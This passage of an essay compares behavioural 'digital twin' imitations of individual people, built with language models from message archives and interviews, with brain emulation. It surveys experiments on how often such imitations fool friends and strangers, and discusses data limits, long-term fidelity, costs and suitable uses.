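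The two papers used different models, information and questions, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains the gap. Peng and colleagues deliberately chose many unfamiliar questions, so their result is the better guide for anyone who wants a copy to respond to something new. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that even a twin that behaves realistically may not be able to replace a survey respondent, because it also has to carry enough information about the particular quantity being measured.

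### Fooling friends

Imitations of a person fool strangers more easily than friends. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of a volunteer from ten years of private messages. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the volunteer's real answers to 60 questions and the imitations' answers by how likely each was to be genuine. The strangers ranked one imitation above the real answers, but the friends put the real answers first more often than any imitation's. All the imitations used a small language model, so a larger one might have done better.

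How well a model imitates someone also depends on the method. In *IMPersona* (2025), language models fine-tuned on a person's messages and given a memory passed as that person 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the best model that received only instructions and examples. Some of the people they fooled were close relatives.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which friends questioned the real person and an impostor in the same ten-minute text chat. The program imitated Wellyanto, using an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. When it competed with one of his friends to pass as him, it won 7 rounds out of 10. When it competed with Wellyanto, people chose him in 13 rounds out of 20. With so few rounds, luck could explain both results.

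The test was also weak. In an earlier experiment with only human players, people picked out their real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is again consistent with guessing. The players had to discuss an assigned topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions. If friends can pass for one another under these conditions, a program may do so without having captured much about the person it imitates.

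### Models of one mouse's visual cortex

Some researchers train programs on recordings from inside the brain, which puts their work somewhere between imitating behaviour and emulating the brain. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues described a network that predicts how individual neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to videos. The network first learned features common to several mice from a large set of recordings, and the researchers could then fit it to a new mouse with much less data. It also predicted responses to kinds of images absent from its training, such as moving dots.

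These models are useful for vision research because a laboratory can try thousands of images on a model and then show the mouse only the most interesting ones. They can be built without a wiring map. But they cover one part of the brain over short periods, and they don't learn or remember as the mouse does. The recordings also require an opening in the skull, a microscope, and neurons altered to glow. Nobody can record a whole human brain in such detail, so a human version would have to rely on much coarser data.

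### What the record leaves out

A record of behaviour contains far less data than a brain is thought to hold. Wellyanto wrote about 39 per cent of the messages in his archive. If his messages averaged seven words, as messages in the game did, he wrote about 1.2 million words, or seven megabytes. djbinder estimates the wiring of one brain at two petabytes, nearly 300 million times as much.

That comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because a language model already encodes a great deal about how people in general talk and think. The record only has to show how one person differs. Many details of the brain's wiring may also have no noticeable effect on behaviour. More data is not enough by itself, though. A camera worn through every waking hour of an 80-year life would record nearly a petabyte of video at two gigabytes an hour, but most of it would show the wearer's surroundings.

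Memories that never affected the record are a harder problem. Suppose two people have left the same messages, interviews and videos, but one has a childhood memory that she has never mentioned or acted on. Training on either record would produce the same program, so it couldn't match both people. It might predict that such a memory was likely, or invent one. No improvement in machine learning could recover the memory from that record, whereas a good enough brain scan might.

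Nobody knows whether a copy would stay faithful for long. Most of the tests used single answers or short chats. The personal chess models did equally well on games from the month after their training data ended, but they were predicting a settled habit. A copy meant to stand in for someone for years would have to learn from new experiences and change its mind as that person would. Attempts to compress an emulation into a smaller network face the same uncertainty, but they have an emulation to learn from.

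Guo and colleagues found that their imitations improved as they added older messages, up to about eight years' worth, and then levelled off or got slightly worse, perhaps because the volunteer had changed. One test of long-term fidelity would be to train a copy on someone's messages up to a certain year, let it learn only from the messages they received after that, and compare its replies with the real ones.

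### Where a behavioural copy would be enough

When a behavioural copy is good enough, it is far cheaper than an emulation. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, while a brain scan might cost tens of billions of dollars. Each request to the language model behind Wellyanto's program cost 3.9 cents, while ten minutes of conversation with an emulation, at $40,000 an hour, would cost about $6,700.

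So a behavioural copy would undercut emulation among customers who want to practise against next week's chess opponent, keep using their own voice after an illness, or have routine messages drafted in their usual manner. These customers want a particular person's style, and can check the result or tolerate mistakes. Some people can't be emulated at all. Capablanca's games survive, but he died in 1942, so no laboratory can scan his brain.

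Imitation is less certain to work for a trusted adviser. A copy could probably repeat her known opinions, but people need her most in unfamiliar situations, where the digital twins did worst. A copy that sounded exactly like her could be more dangerous than an obviously poor one, because people would trust it.

A behavioural copy would not help someone study how a particular brain works, since its internal workings need not resemble the brain's. It also would not satisfy most people who want to survive. On biological theories of identity, it would fail for the same reason an emulation would, and on psychological theories, it would lack many of the necessary memories. A few people might accept a partial likeness as partial survival, but it would offer them much less than a good emulation could.

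Some bereaved relatives might be happy to hear a grandmother's stories again in her own voice, which a program could provide from letters and recordings. Others might want to ask her about something she never discussed with anyone, and the program could only make up an answer.
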